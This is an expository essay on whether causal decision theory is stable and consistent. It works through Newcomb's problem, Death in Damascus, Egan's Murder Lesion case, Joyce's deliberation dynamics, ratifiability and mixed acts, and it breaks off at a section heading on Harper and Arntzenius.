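# Is causal decision theory stable and consistent? Its amendments, its remaining failures and the logical alternative

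## Causal decision theory and three kinds of consistency

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what its choice will bring about. Its standard rule is to maximize expected utility, which is the average value of an act's outcomes across the possible states of the world, weighted by how probable each state is. Two schools disagree about the weights. Evidential decision theory (EDT) weights each state by its probability given the act, so the best act is the one that would be the best news. Causal decision theory (CDT) evaluates an act only by what it would cause. CDT is the more widely held of the two among philosophers who distinguish them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*.

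The two theories agree in most everyday choices, because an act that is a good sign of an outcome usually also causes it. Problems arise when an act is a sign of an outcome it doesn't cause.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known case of this kind, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor with an excellent record has already guessed what she will do. The opaque box contains the million if the predictor expected her to one-box, and is empty if the predictor expected her to two-box. She knows all this, and nothing she does now can change the contents.

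| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The two theories evaluate an act $A$ as follows, where $P$ is the agent's probability and $u$ the utility of the outcome:

$$\text{EDT: } V(A)=\sum_i P(S_i\mid A)\,u(A,S_i)\qquad\qquad \text{CDT: } U(A)=\sum_i P(K_i)\,u(A,K_i)$$

Suppose the predictor is right 99 percent of the time. The opaque box is then 99 percent likely to be full given that the agent takes one box, and 99 percent likely to be empty given that she takes both. With dollars as utility, the evidential formula gives $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both, the figures in Slate's *Thinking inside the boxes* (2002). With these payoffs, EDT favors one box whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05 percent.

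The causal formula uses the same value in both rows for the agent's probability $p$ that the box is full. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000p$ dollars and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000p + 1,000$ dollars, so two-boxing is worth 1,000 dollars more whatever $p$ is.

So everything turns on whether the weights may vary with the act. The causal theorist's reason for holding them fixed is that evidence for a good state is no help in producing it. Robert Stalnaker made the point in the letter that first proposed a causal formula, written in 1972. An act can raise one's probability for a desirable state while contributing nothing to it, and Stalnaker (1980), in *Letter to David Lewis*, remarked that "only an ostrich would count this as any sort of reason" to act. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, describes a medical case with the same structure. Suppose a gene causes both lung cancer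 and a liking for cigarettes, and smoking itself is harmless. Abstaining would then be good news about one's genes, but it would not alter them, and a person who enjoys smoking would give up the pleasure for nothing. (Some evidentialists, Ellery Eells among them, have argued that an agent who knows her own desires already has the news, so that a careful evidentialist can smoke too.)

### Which states belong in the causal formula

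The two formulas use different letters because each $K_i$ has to be a state that the agent cannot influence. Otherwise, using the formula leads to bad decisions. Suppose a student values passing an exam at 10 and studying at −1. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail. If he uses "pass" and "fail" as his states and gives them fixed weights, not studying wins by 1 whatever those weights are.

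His mistake is to ignore that studying affects which of those states comes about. The states he needs describe how passing depends on studying: he would pass either way, he would pass only if he studied, or he would fail either way. Suppose he assigns them probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. Studying is then worth $0.8 \times 10 - 1 = 7$, and not studying is worth $0.3 \times 10 = 3$. David Lewis, one of the founders of CDT, called such states dependency hypotheses. Each is a complete account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does now.

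The same mistake is possible in Newcomb's problem. Someone might take "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong" as the states, with fixed weights of 0.99 and 0.01. The causal formula would then give $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, the same figures as evidential decision theory. But the agent can influence whether the predictor is right. If the box is full, taking both makes the prediction false. She cannot influence the contents of the box, so the states must describe those contents.

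CDT has several versions. Stalnaker used the probabilities of conditionals ("if I were to do this, that would happen"), while Lewis and Brian Skyrms built the causal information into the states. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, shows that the founders' formulas agree under fairly mild assumptions, for instance that each outcome has a definite chance on each act. The choice of version doesn't affect the cases below.

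### The dominance argument

The argument for taking both boxes does not depend on probabilities. If the opaque box is full, two-boxing yields $1,001,000 and one-boxing $1,000,000. If it is empty, two-boxing yields $1,000 and one-boxing nothing. Two-boxing is better by $1,000 in each state, and the agent has no influence over which state she is in. The argument relies on causal dominance, the principle that an agent should not choose an act if another act has a better outcome in every state that lies outside her influence. The principle looks hard to deny, although it would justify the student's fallacy if the final condition were dropped.

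The standard objection is that people who take one box tend to leave with a million dollars and people who take both tend to leave with a thousand. Causal theorists answer that the predictor has arranged to reward irrationality, and that a rational agent who meets such a predictor is unlucky, not mistaken. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), who defend a rival to both theories in *Functional Decision Theory*, find this answer inadequate. They grant that one can invent a dilemma that rewards any rule, such as always picking the act that comes first in the alphabet, and that success there proves nothing. But Newcomb's predictor responds only to the act she expects, however the agent arrives at it. They add that calling one-boxing irrational assumes the point in dispute. That seems fair, but it doesn't refute the dominance argument, since the one-boxer still passes up $1,000 she could have taken.

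Whichever side is right, CDT's advice in this problem stays the same whatever the agent expects to do. Her opinions about what she will do, called her act probabilities, affect how much money she expects the box to contain. Gallow, in *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, gives the figures for a predictor who is right 80 percent of the time. An agent certain that she will take the extra $1,000 values taking it at $201,000 and refusing it at $200,000. An agent certain that she will refuse it values the same two acts at $801,000 and $800,000, so taking it still ranks higher.

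### Death in Damascus

In other problems the ranking changes too. Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, developed Stalnaker's proposal, distinguished it from the evidential theory, and presented a case that causal theorists have discussed ever since. The case is a variant of a story in Somerset Maugham's play *Sheppey*, and Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, notes that versions of the story go back to the ninth century or earlier.

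A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and says he will come for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo overnight, and Death finds him there the next day. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo.

Gibbard and Harper turn this into a decision problem by letting the man know how Death works. Death writes an appointment book weeks in advance, based on highly reliable predictions. The book names one city for tomorrow. The man dies if he is in that city and lives if he is in the other.

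| | Book says Damascus | Book says Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | Dies | Lives |
| Go to Aleppo | Lives | Dies |

Neither act dominates the other here, so CDT's recommendation depends on the man's probabilities. The entry in the book is already fixed, so the two columns are proper causal states. Let survival be worth 10 and death 0, and let $q$ be his probability that the entry is Aleppo. Staying then has an expected utility of $10q$, and going has an expected utility of $10(1-q)$. Under CDT, he should choose the city he thinks is less likely to be in the book.

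But $q$ depends on where he expects to be. Suppose the predictions are 99 percent reliable for either city, and let $a$ be the probability he gives to his going to Aleppo. Then

$$q = 0.99a + 0.01(1-a).$$

| His probability of going to Aleppo ($a$) | Probability that the book says Aleppo ($q$) | Value of staying | Value of going | CDT recommends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.108 | 1.08 | 8.92 | Going |
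| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 5 | Neither over the other |
| 0.9 | 0.892 | 8.92 | 1.08 | Staying |

If he expects to stay in Damascus, he thinks Death will probably be there, and CDT recommends going to Aleppo. But if he then becomes confident that he will go, he has strong evidence that the book lists Aleppo, and CDT recommends staying. If he settles on staying, CDT recommends Aleppo again. The two cities tie only when he thinks Death is equally likely to be in either.

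The same reversal occurs at any reliability above one half, not just 99 percent, provided the predictions are equally reliable for both cities. A less reliable predictor only narrows the gap between the two values. At each stage the man applies the causal formula correctly to the beliefs he then has. But neither city is ratifiable, meaning that if he supposes he has decided on either one, the other has the higher causal expected utility.

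EDT avoids this problem but gives him little guidance. His chance of survival is 1 percent given that he stays and 1 percent given that he goes, so both acts are worth 0.1, however confident he is about what he will do.

### Three different demands

A critic who calls CDT inconsistent may mean any of three things. Death in Damascus illustrates only one of them, decision instability, in which a theory's advice changes as the probabilities the agent assigns to her own acts change. Critics who raise this complaint want the advice to stay the same throughout a single deliberation, as the agent makes up her mind.

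Dynamic consistency requires that an agent's later self choose what she now wants it to choose, provided she learns nothing relevant in between. A CDT agent can violate this requirement in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that she would gladly bind herself to one-boxing if offered the chance before the prediction, because the commitment would then help cause the million to be there. But if she has not bound herself by the time the prediction is made, she takes both boxes.

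On the 99 percent figures, she can expect $990,000 if bound and $11,000 if not, so the binding is worth up to $979,000 to her. A causal theorist can accept this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the position that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box beforehand, although one-boxing remains irrational when the time comes. That may be a good defense of the later choice, but anyone who takes this position concedes that the agent's earlier and later preferences conflict.

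Reflective consistency applies to a decision theory as a whole and requires that an agent who uses the theory would choose to keep using it. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, imagine a CDT agent who can rewrite its own decision procedure and is about to be copied and play a prisoner's dilemma against the copy. In this game, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate. If the agent keeps using CDT, it and its copy will both defect and get 1 each, whereas they would get 2 each by cooperating. Before the copying, CDT therefore recommends that the agent stop using CDT.

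Soares and Fallenstein call CDT "unstable under reflection" on this ground, borrowing a term from earlier philosophers. The label is unfortunate because "unstable" also describes the man in Damascus, whose problem is quite different. He is following CDT and has no wish to replace it, but whenever he settles on one city, it recommends the other.

A theory can meet one of these demands and fail another. In Newcomb's problem, CDT gives the same advice whatever probabilities the agent assigns to the available acts, so there is no decision instability. It is still dynamically inconsistent, because the earlier self wants the later self to do something the later self will not do. In Death in Damascus, CDT's advice is unstable but does not violate dynamic consistency, which applies only when the agent has learned nothing relevant. The advice to the man changes because he has learned which way he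 is leaning, and that is relevant to where Death will be.

Gallow counts EDT as stable because its verdicts do not depend on how likely the agent thinks she is to choose each act. But Soares and Fallenstein hold that an evidential agent, like a causal one, would sometimes want to modify its own decision procedure.

Dynamic and reflective consistency are harder to distinguish, since an agent who wants to change her theory often just wants to change a later act. But she can also want to change her theory without wanting to change any act. Suppose a predictor pays a million dollars to anyone who decides by the alphabetical rule, and suppose that the alphabetical rule and CDT pick the same act in the choice at hand. A CDT agent offered the switch in advance would take it, even though her earlier and later selves agree on what to do and disagree only about the procedure for choosing it. Yudkowsky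 and Soares call dilemmas unfair when they reward or punish a decision procedure directly, and hardly any theory could meet a demand for reflective consistency that counted such cases.

"Is CDT consistent?" is therefore three questions, and the proposed repairs address them to different degrees. Two of the repairs, letting the agent update on her own inclinations and then letting her randomize, are responses to decision instability. Logical decision theories, on which an agent chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure wherever that output matters, are motivated more by the other two complaints. Updating on her own inclinations makes almost no difference to what the agent should choose in Newcomb's problem. As Armendt observes, an agent who notices that she is inclined to take both boxes becomes more confident that the opaque box is empty, but this gives her no reason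 to think that leaving the $1,000 behind would be better.

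## Updating on one's own inclinations

Death in Damascus is awkward for CDT, but hardly anyone thinks that either city is plainly the right choice. A case in which CDT gave a definite but plainly wrong answer would be worse. Andy Egan's *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (2005, published in a journal in 2007) offers several such cases, and much of the recent work on self-updating replies to it. An agent who self-updates revises her beliefs about the world in light of what she finds herself inclined to do, then evaluates her acts again.

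### Egan's counterexamples

Paul has a button that would kill all psychopaths. He would much prefer a world without psychopaths, but he would rather live among them than die, and he is quite confident that only a psychopath would press the button. He initially thinks he probably isn't one. CDT weights the outcomes by that belief, so his risk of dying counts for little and pressing has the higher expected utility. Egan thinks pressing would be irrational and reports that nearly everyone shares this intuition.

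Egan's other main case, Murder Lesion, is easier to calculate with because James Joyce's *Regret and instability in causal decision theory* (2012) supplies a full set of numbers. Mary has a gun aimed at a despot, Alfred. Life in her country will improve if she kills him, but if she shoots and misses, he will make it much worse. One person in five has a brain lesion that makes them more able to go through with shooting but also makes their hands tremble. Eight in ten people with the lesion can bring themselves to shoot, and they always miss, while only one in ten people without it can, and they always hit. Mary has no evidence that she differs from the rest of the population, so she starts with these figures as her own probabilities.

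| | Lesion | No lesion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoots | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Refrains | 0.04 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Total | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1 |

Killing Alfred is worth 10, shooting and missing is worth −30, and refraining is worth 0 either way. Mary cannot influence whether she has the lesion, so "lesion" and "no lesion" are proper causal states, and

$$U(\text{shoot})=0.2(-30)+0.8(10)=2,\qquad U(\text{refrain})=0.$$

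CDT therefore seems to recommend shooting. But two thirds of the people who shoot have the lesion (0.16 out of 0.24), so if Mary learned that she was about to shoot, she would expect to miss.

Egan takes CDT to be an attempt to formalize the advice "do what you expect will bring about the best results". The formula holds fixed the agent's initial opinions about what causes what. That does no harm in Newcomb's problem. In Murder Lesion, though, the act is evidence about its own effects, and by following the formula Mary does something she can expect to turn out badly. Egan also gives the example of a time traveler who wants to save a document from the library of Alexandria. As long as she has no firm opinion about whether she will try to prevent the fire, she might be confident that she could prevent it if she tried. Yet she knows the fire happened, so she knows any attempt will fail.

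Egan admits to having no better theory. An obvious candidate is to evaluate each act by the causal opinions the agent would have after learning that she had done it. Melissa Fusco, in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, shows where this leads. Write $A\Rightarrow S$ for "if I did $A$, $S$ would result". In any situation where Mary does shoot, "if I shot, I would hit" is true exactly when she hits. So

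$$P(A\Rightarrow S\mid A)=P(S\mid A),$$

and the right-hand side is the weight that EDT uses. Shooting is then worth $\tfrac23(-30)+\tfrac13(10)\approx-16.7$, and Mary refrains. But the same rule takes one box in Newcomb's problem, where Egan agrees with the causal theorists. Fusco proves a similar result for Lewis's version of CDT, in which acts bring about chances and not definite outcomes. Arif Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, likewise concludes that if Newcomb's problem doesn't refute CDT, Egan's cases don't either.

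This means that a critic who accepts two-boxing cannot fault Mary for shooting simply by pointing to what she will believe once she has acted, though it doesn't make shooting look any wiser.

### Joyce's reply

Joyce agrees that Mary should not shoot straightaway, but denies that CDT requires her to. Egan's calculation assumes that an agent must act on whatever opinions she has at the moment. Joyce replaces this assumption with two principles. Under Current Evaluation, an agent evaluates her acts at any time by their causal expected utility, using the probabilities she has then. Under Full Information, she acts on those evaluations only if her probabilities reflect all the evidence that is freely available to her and relevant to what her acts would cause.

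He compares Mary to a blackjack player who has seen one of her cards, a seven, and could look at the other without penalty. She should take another card if her total is 16 or less. Without looking, she puts her chance of having at least 17 at 0.4, which makes taking a card the better bet. Her arithmetic is correct, but it would be silly to act on it before looking.

Mary hasn't yet considered her own preference as evidence. Once she works out that shooting is worth 2, she learns that she prefers to shoot. If she also regards herself as free to do what she prefers, she should now think it more than 24 percent likely that she will shoot. Shooters tend to have the lesion, so her probability for the lesion should also rise, which makes the figure of 2 out of date.

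This depends on her preference being evidence about the lesion. Joyce also considers a version in which a device in Mary's brain switches the lesion on at the moment of choice with a frequency of 0.2, whatever she prefers. Learning her preference then doesn't change the probability of the lesion, and CDT recommends shooting. Joyce accepts this because she is in the same position as a healthy person whose gun misfires one time in five. He argues that a version can threaten CDT only if her preference is evidence about the lesion, and that in those versions, under Full Information, she may not act on her initial probabilities.

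Causal theorists often wrote as if an agent could rely on her first calculation, which is odd if CDT always required her to update on her own inclinations. Joyce attributes this to Newcomb's problem, the case they built the theory for. Suppose that shooting and missing were worth 1 instead of −30. Shooting would then be worth $10-9P(\text{lesion})$, which is above 0 whatever Mary thinks about the lesion, so she could safely act on her first calculation. Cases like that make it easy to conclude that CDT tells agents to ignore what their inclinations indicate. Joyce thinks this misidentifies where CDT and EDT disagree. In his view, Mary should use everything her inclinations reveal about what her acts would cause, but she should evaluate shooting and refraining by the same set of beliefs.

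### Deliberation step by step

To find out where Mary ends up, Joyce uses a model of deliberation that Brian Skyrms published in 1990. It works like this:

1. The agent computes the causal expected utility of each act from her current probabilities.
2. She averages these values, weighting each by her probability of doing the act. Skyrms calls the average the status quo.
3. She raises the probabilities of acts that are better than the status quo and lowers the probabilities of acts that are worse.
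4. She adjusts her probabilities for the states to fit her new act probabilities.
5. She repeats the process until another round would change nothing. She is then in a deliberational equilibrium.

Many rules would do for the third step. Joyce's example, the Bayesian rule, multiplies each act's probability by the ratio of its utility to the status quo:

$$p_{t+1}(A)=p_t(A)\,\frac{U_t(A)}{\sum_B p_t(B)\,U_t(B)}.$$

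This works only if the worst outcome is worth 0, so we add 30 to every utility. Shooting is then worth 32 and refraining 30, and the status quo is worth $0.24\times32+0.76\times30=30.48$. Mary's probability of shooting rises from 0.24 to $0.24\times32/30.48$, or about 0.252.

For the fourth step, suppose she keeps the probability of the lesion given each act where it started, at 2/3 if she shoots and 1/19 if she refrains. If $p$ is her probability of shooting, then

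$$P(\text{lesion})=\tfrac23\,p+\tfrac1{19}(1-p).$$

After one round this comes to 0.207, and shooting is worth 1.71 on the original scale instead of 2. Further rounds go as follows.

| Round | Probability of shooting | Probability of the lesion | Value of shooting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.240 | 0.200 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.252 | 0.207 | 1.71 |
| 2 | 0.263 | 0.214 | 1.45 |
| 5 | 0.287 | 0.229 | 0.86 |
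| 10 | 0.308 | 0.242 | 0.34 |
| Limit | 0.321 | 0.250 | 0 |

Shooting remains better than refraining as she deliberates, but its advantage shrinks because she considers a miss more likely as she grows more confident that she will shoot. Deliberation stops when the probability of the lesion reaches 0.25, because the two acts are then equally good ($10-40\times0.25=0$).

The 0.25 probability of the lesion follows from the utilities alone, but the 0.32 probability of shooting depends on what Mary holds fixed. If she instead kept the probability of shooting at 0.8 for people with the lesion and 0.1 for people without it, her own probability of shooting would settle at 0.275. Joyce lists several views Mary might take of how the lesion works and doesn't choose between them, because the probability of the lesion ends up at 0.25 on all of them.

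Whether Mary gets there depends on how fast she changes her mind. The online simulator *Deliberation Dynamics* uses another rule, Nash dynamics, which favors an act according to how far its utility exceeds that of the status quo. If Mary simply added the whole excess to the act's probability and rescaled, her probability of shooting would jump from 0.24 to 0.70, fall to 0.09, rise to 0.85 and keep swinging. Armendt notes that rules that update in separate rounds can oscillate like this, and that plausible ones settle down if the adjustments shrink over time. In the continuous version that Khan describes, an act's probability changes at a rate proportional to its lead over the alternative.

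The man in Damascus also reaches an equilibrium, at the even odds where his two cities tie. Khan considers a version in which fleeing costs him 1. The two cities then tie when he gives Aleppo a 45 percent chance of being in the book, which at 99 percent reliability means a probability of about 0.449 that he will go. (Khan gives 0.474, which doesn't fit these payoffs.)

### Ratifiability

In equilibrium, shooting and refraining are both worth 0 to Mary. Joyce concludes that she may shoot, refrain, or let a chance device decide, with any odds she likes. Many people will still object to shooting. Whichever act she decides on, she will immediately wish she had chosen the other.

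The concept of ratifiability makes this objection precise. Richard Jeffrey, the founder of the modern evidential theory, introduced it in the early 1980s. Rabinowicz (2012), in *Ratifiability and stability*, states Jeffrey's maxim as an instruction to make decisions that one can ratify once one has made them. Jeffrey hoped that it would lead an evidentialist to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Two-boxing is better by $1,000 whichever act she has decided on, so it is the only ratifiable act.

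Jeffrey wanted a decision theory free of causal notions. But Skyrms (1990) points out in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* that Jeffrey never defined ratifiability precisely within his system, and that a precise definition requires states outside the agent's influence, which only causal judgment can identify. According to *Back to ratificationism?*, a popular response to unstable cases in the early 1980s was to add ratifiability to CDT as a further condition. Joyce reports that causal theorists including Paul Weirich and William Harper (1986), in *Mixed strategies and ratifiability in causal decision theory*, held that a rational agent can choose only ratifiable acts.

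Let $\delta A$ be the proposition that the agent has irrevocably decided on $A$. Then $A$ is ratifiable exactly when, for every alternative $B$,

$$U(A\mid\delta A)\ \ge\ U(B\mid\delta A),\qquad\text{where}\quad U(B\mid\delta A)=\sum_i P(K_i\mid\delta A)\,u(B,K_i).$$

The agent supposes that she has decided on $A$, updates her beliefs about the causal states, and compares all her acts by those beliefs. Joyce assumes that Mary's decision tells her as much about the lesion as the act itself would. With the lesion's probability fixed at 2/3 given shooting and 1/19 given refraining, the results are:

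| | Value of shooting | Value of refraining |
|---|---|---|
| Supposing she has decided to shoot | −16.7 | 0 |
| Supposing she has decided to refrain | 7.9 | 0 |

Neither act is ratifiable, and this would also be true with other numbers. In equilibrium her probability for the lesion is 0.25, which is an average of its probability given that she shoots and its probability given that she refrains. If shooting is any evidence of the lesion, the first must be above 0.25 and the second below it.

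Joyce's defense of both acts is that the present value of shooting already includes these regrets. Weight each value by the probability of the decision that goes with it:

$$0.321\times(-16.7)+0.679\times7.9\approx0.$$

Mary is less likely to decide to shoot than to refrain, but she would regret shooting more. The two possibilities cancel exactly, so if she then marked shooting down again for being unratifiable, she would be counting the same regrets twice. She also can't be sure now that her regrets would be justified. She will regret shooting if she shoots, but she now thinks it only 25 percent likely that she has the lesion and that shooting would be a mistake, and 75 percent likely that refraining would be one.

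The argument is harder to accept when the correlation is very strong. Joyce considers an equilibrium in which people with the lesion shoot 99.9 percent of the time and people without it 0.1 percent of the time. After deciding to shoot, Mary would be about 99.7 percent sure of missing. Joyce still permits her to shoot. He says that almost everyone who shoots misses, but almost everyone who refrains gives up a certain kill, and that her probabilities for the two mistakes balance as before.

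Joyce also distrusts the intuition that she must refrain from shooting. Refraining looks like the safe status quo, and people tend to be more cautious about gains than their own beliefs and desires warrant. Suppose Alfred is on his way to murder ten innocent people, so refraining is worth −10, killing him 0, and shooting and missing −40. This is the original problem with 10 subtracted from every outcome, yet some people become less comfortable with letting him go. That weakens the intuition somewhat but doesn't show that it is wrong, and Joyce doesn't test how many people would change their minds.

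### Regret as a defect

Frank Arntzenius (2008) takes regret more seriously. Joyce reports that Arntzenius thinks a rational person cannot foresee regretting her decisions, and that Egan's cases show CDT is unsatisfactory as it stands. To fix it, Arntzenius adds the requirement that a rational agent's probabilities for her acts be in equilibrium when she finishes deliberating.

Arntzenius appeals to a principle about learning. If an agent's desires will change only because she gets new evidence, the value she gives an act now should equal the weighted average of the values she might give it later. Joyce accepts this but denies that it rules out foreseeable regret. In equilibrium, Mary values shooting at 0. She expects that value to fall to −16.7 if she decides to shoot and rise to 7.9 if she decides to refrain. The weighted average is 0, as the principle requires, but she is certain to regret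 her decision because either decision will make her prefer the other act.

Joyce would let foreseen regret rule out an act only when it makes the act worth less than some alternative before the agent has chosen, and Mary's regrets do not do this. He gives the example of someone about to eat a very hot pepper when an expert tells her that she will regret it. The warning already lowers the value of eating the pepper, so she should not eat it.

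An example from Anil Gupta, which Egan discusses, makes ratifiability look like a poor guide even when a ratifiable act exists. An agent can smoke a cigar, smoke a cigarette or abstain. People inclined to smoke one would be slightly better off smoking the other and much worse off abstaining. People inclined to abstain would be slightly worse off smoking either. The following numbers fit this description.

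| | Inclined to cigars | Inclined to cigarettes | Inclined to abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigar | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Cigarette | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Suppose an agent can smoke a cigar, smoke a cigarette or abstain. If each decision is a reliable sign of the matching inclination, abstaining is the only ratifiable act. Suppose also that she feels a strong urge to smoke and gives the three inclinations probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, respectively. A cigar and a cigarette are each worth 9.49 to her, and abstaining is worth 0.2. Joyce says it would be crazy to abstain merely because abstaining is ratifiable.

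Skyrms proves a theorem that fits this verdict. If an agent becomes certain of an act, the act stays ratifiable up to the moment of choice, and the probabilities of the states given the acts change continuously, then the act maximizes causal expected utility at that moment. So if Gupta's smoker somehow became certain that she would abstain, abstaining would be best by her new beliefs. But the theorem gives her no reason to move toward that certainty, because abstaining would be a poor choice on her present beliefs.

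### Must deliberation reach equilibrium?

Joyce and Arntzenius agree that an agent should decide from equilibrium, but Arntzenius presents this as an addition to CDT, while Joyce thinks CDT has always required it. Armendt rejects both positions. On his view, CDT correctly evaluates an agent's options at every moment, using the beliefs she has then. If Mary must act at once on her initial beliefs, she should shoot. If she has thought long enough to suspect that she has the lesion, she should refrain, and if she reaches equilibrium, she should break the tie however she likes.

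Armendt uses this to explain Egan's intuition. A reader who imagines Mary choosing to shoot takes one step of deliberation on her behalf, concludes that she will miss, and stops. Given that belief, refraining is better, and CDT agrees. But if Mary then expected to refrain, she would have reason to think she lacked the lesion, and shooting would look better again. Nothing in the example justifies stopping after exactly one step.

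This is a good account of why the intuition is so strong. It also commits Armendt to saying that Mary acts rationally if she shoots after her first calculation, having had no chance to think further, which is close to the verdict that Egan found absurd. But Armendt has a point that thinking takes time, and an agent with something urgent to do may be right to stop before reaching equilibrium. Joyce's principle covers only free evidence. Since Mary would be indifferent in equilibrium anyway, Armendt suggests that anyone who recognizes a problem of this type can skip the deliberation and just pick an option.

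Full Information is also harder to derive from CDT than Joyce's blackjack comparison suggests. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz (2023), in *The Value of Evidence and Ratificationism*, notes the well-known result that orthodox CDT can forbid an agent to gather even free evidence when gathering it is itself a sign of something she can't influence. So CDT does not imply in general that an agent should collect all the free evidence before acting. The result concerns acts of inquiry, and noticing one's own preference is perhaps too automatic to count as one. Still, Joyce seems to need Full Information as a separate principle of rationality.

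In *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Ahmed takes standard CDT to recommend that Paul press the Psychopath Button. Wolfgang Schwarz, who discusses the book, thinks that CDT properly understood leaves Paul undecided about pressing and unsure whether he is a psychopath. Ahmed treats replies like Schwarz's as alternatives to CDT and argues that they fail in any case. Whether to call the amended theory "CDT" is partly a matter of words. Both versions use the same causal formula, but the amended one also restricts which beliefs an agent may act on.

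### Probabilities for one's own acts

Every step of Mary's deliberation uses her probability that she will shoot. Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn deny that an agent can have probabilities for the acts she is choosing among. If they are right, an agent cannot begin to update on her own inclinations.

Spohn's case rests on the link between probabilities and betting. If Mary thinks rain is 30 percent likely, the odds at which she will bet on rain reflect that. But if someone offers her a bet that she will shoot, the prize gives her a reason to shoot. The odds she accepts then reflect how much she wants to shoot rather than how likely she thinks she is to do it. Levi worries that deliberation leaves no room for prediction. An agent who is sure that she will choose rationally, and who can work out which acts are irrational, must give those acts a probability of zero. She then stops regarding them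 as open to her before decision theory can be used to rule them out.

One reply to Spohn is that even if bets are a bad way to measure act probabilities, agents may still have them. Offering Mary the bet changes her situation, but she may already have had an opinion about what she would do. Her problem is also hard to state without act probabilities. She gives the lesion a probability of 0.2 overall, 2/3 if she shoots and 1/19 if she refrains, and these figures are consistent only if her probability of shooting is 0.24. Anyone who bans act probabilities has to say that at least one of the three is not an opinion she can hold while deliberating. That would block Joyce's reply but also weaken Egan's objection, which uses the same figures.

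Levi's worry is harder to dismiss, because Skyrms proves something close to it. Suppose an agent knows that she will receive some information, update on it and then choose an act that is best by her new beliefs. Suppose she also knows which act she will choose for each thing she might learn, including how she will break ties. If $A$ is best given each piece of information that would lead her to choose it, then $A$ is best given that she learns one of them. She chooses $A$ exactly when she learns one of them, so $A$ is best given that she chooses it, which makes it ratifiable. The same reasoning applies to every act she might choose, so she must already be certain that she will choose a ratifiable act.

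In Newcomb's problem, this makes her certain from the start that she will take both boxes. In Murder Lesion, if shooting and refraining are her only options, neither act is ratifiable, so no agent in Mary's position can know that much about herself. This result doesn't apply to Joyce's Mary, because in equilibrium she doesn't know how she will break the tie. Joyce concedes, though, that a perfectly rational and free agent could never hold Mary's initial beliefs, since such an agent would not think herself unlikely to do what she already judged best. On his account, self-updating is how imperfect agents reason their way to the beliefs a perfect agent would have had from the start.

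Joyce's reply therefore assumes that Mary trusts herself to do what she judges best. Suppose she thinks that the lesion acts directly on her trigger finger, so that her probability of shooting must stay between 0.1 and 0.8. Even if missing did no harm and shooting was plainly the better act, she would still have to think it at least 20 percent likely that she wouldn't shoot. Joyce says that such an agent does not see herself as fully free, and that without this freedom it is unclear whether she faces a decision at all. But many people who have made up their minds still doubt that they will go through with it, and it seems too strong to say that they have nothing to decide.

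## Choosing at random when no act is stable

Self-updating leaves both Mary and the man in Damascus with two tied acts, neither of them ratifiable. The second amendment to CDT lets such agents choose a mixed act, which means using a chance device with set odds to decide what to do. For example, the man could toss a coin and go to Aleppo if it lands heads or stay in Damascus if it lands tails. The hope is that some mixed act will be ratifiable when no ordinary ("pure") act is.

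### Death in Damascus with a cost of fleeing

*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) uses a version of the case in which fleeing costs money and Death is a perfect predictor. With the paper's payoffs multiplied by 1,000, the man values his life at $1,000,000 and must pay $1,000 to flee.

| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | $0 | $1,000,000 |
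| Flee to Aleppo | $999,000 | −$1,000 |

Let $f$ be the man's probability that he will flee. Since Death's predictions are perfect, $f$ is also his probability that Death is in Aleppo. In dollars,

$$U(\text{stay})=1{,}000{,}000f,\qquad U(\text{flee})=999{,}000-1{,}000{,}000f.$$

If he is certain that he will stay, fleeing is better by $999,000. If he is certain that he will flee, staying is better by $1,001,000. The difference changes smoothly in between and reaches zero when his probability of fleeing is 0.4995, at which point each act is worth $499,500. EDT has no such difficulty, because he will die whichever city he chooses and so should stay and save the $1,000.

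With more than two acts, the proof that a stable point exists uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. Suppose there are three acts. The agent's possible act probabilities then form a triangle, with certainty of one act at each corner, and a rule for self-updating moves her from each point of the triangle to some point of the same triangle. If the rule always takes nearby points to nearby points, the theorem says that it must leave at least one point where it was. (Similarly, if someone lays a crumpled map of a city on the ground in that city, some point of the map lies directly above the place it represents.)

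For an unmoved point to be an equilibrium worth having, the rule must leave the agent's probabilities unchanged only when no act is better than her present state. Nash dynamics meets this condition. The Bayesian rule that Mary used does not, because it multiplies probabilities and so can never raise one from zero. Certainty of any act would therefore count as stable. The theorem also doesn't show that deliberation will reach the stable point. Schwarz points out that the proof depends on how one values a state of indecision. The usual measure, the status quo in Skyrms's model, is a weighted average that is sometimes wrong.

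### What Harper and Arntzenius proposed

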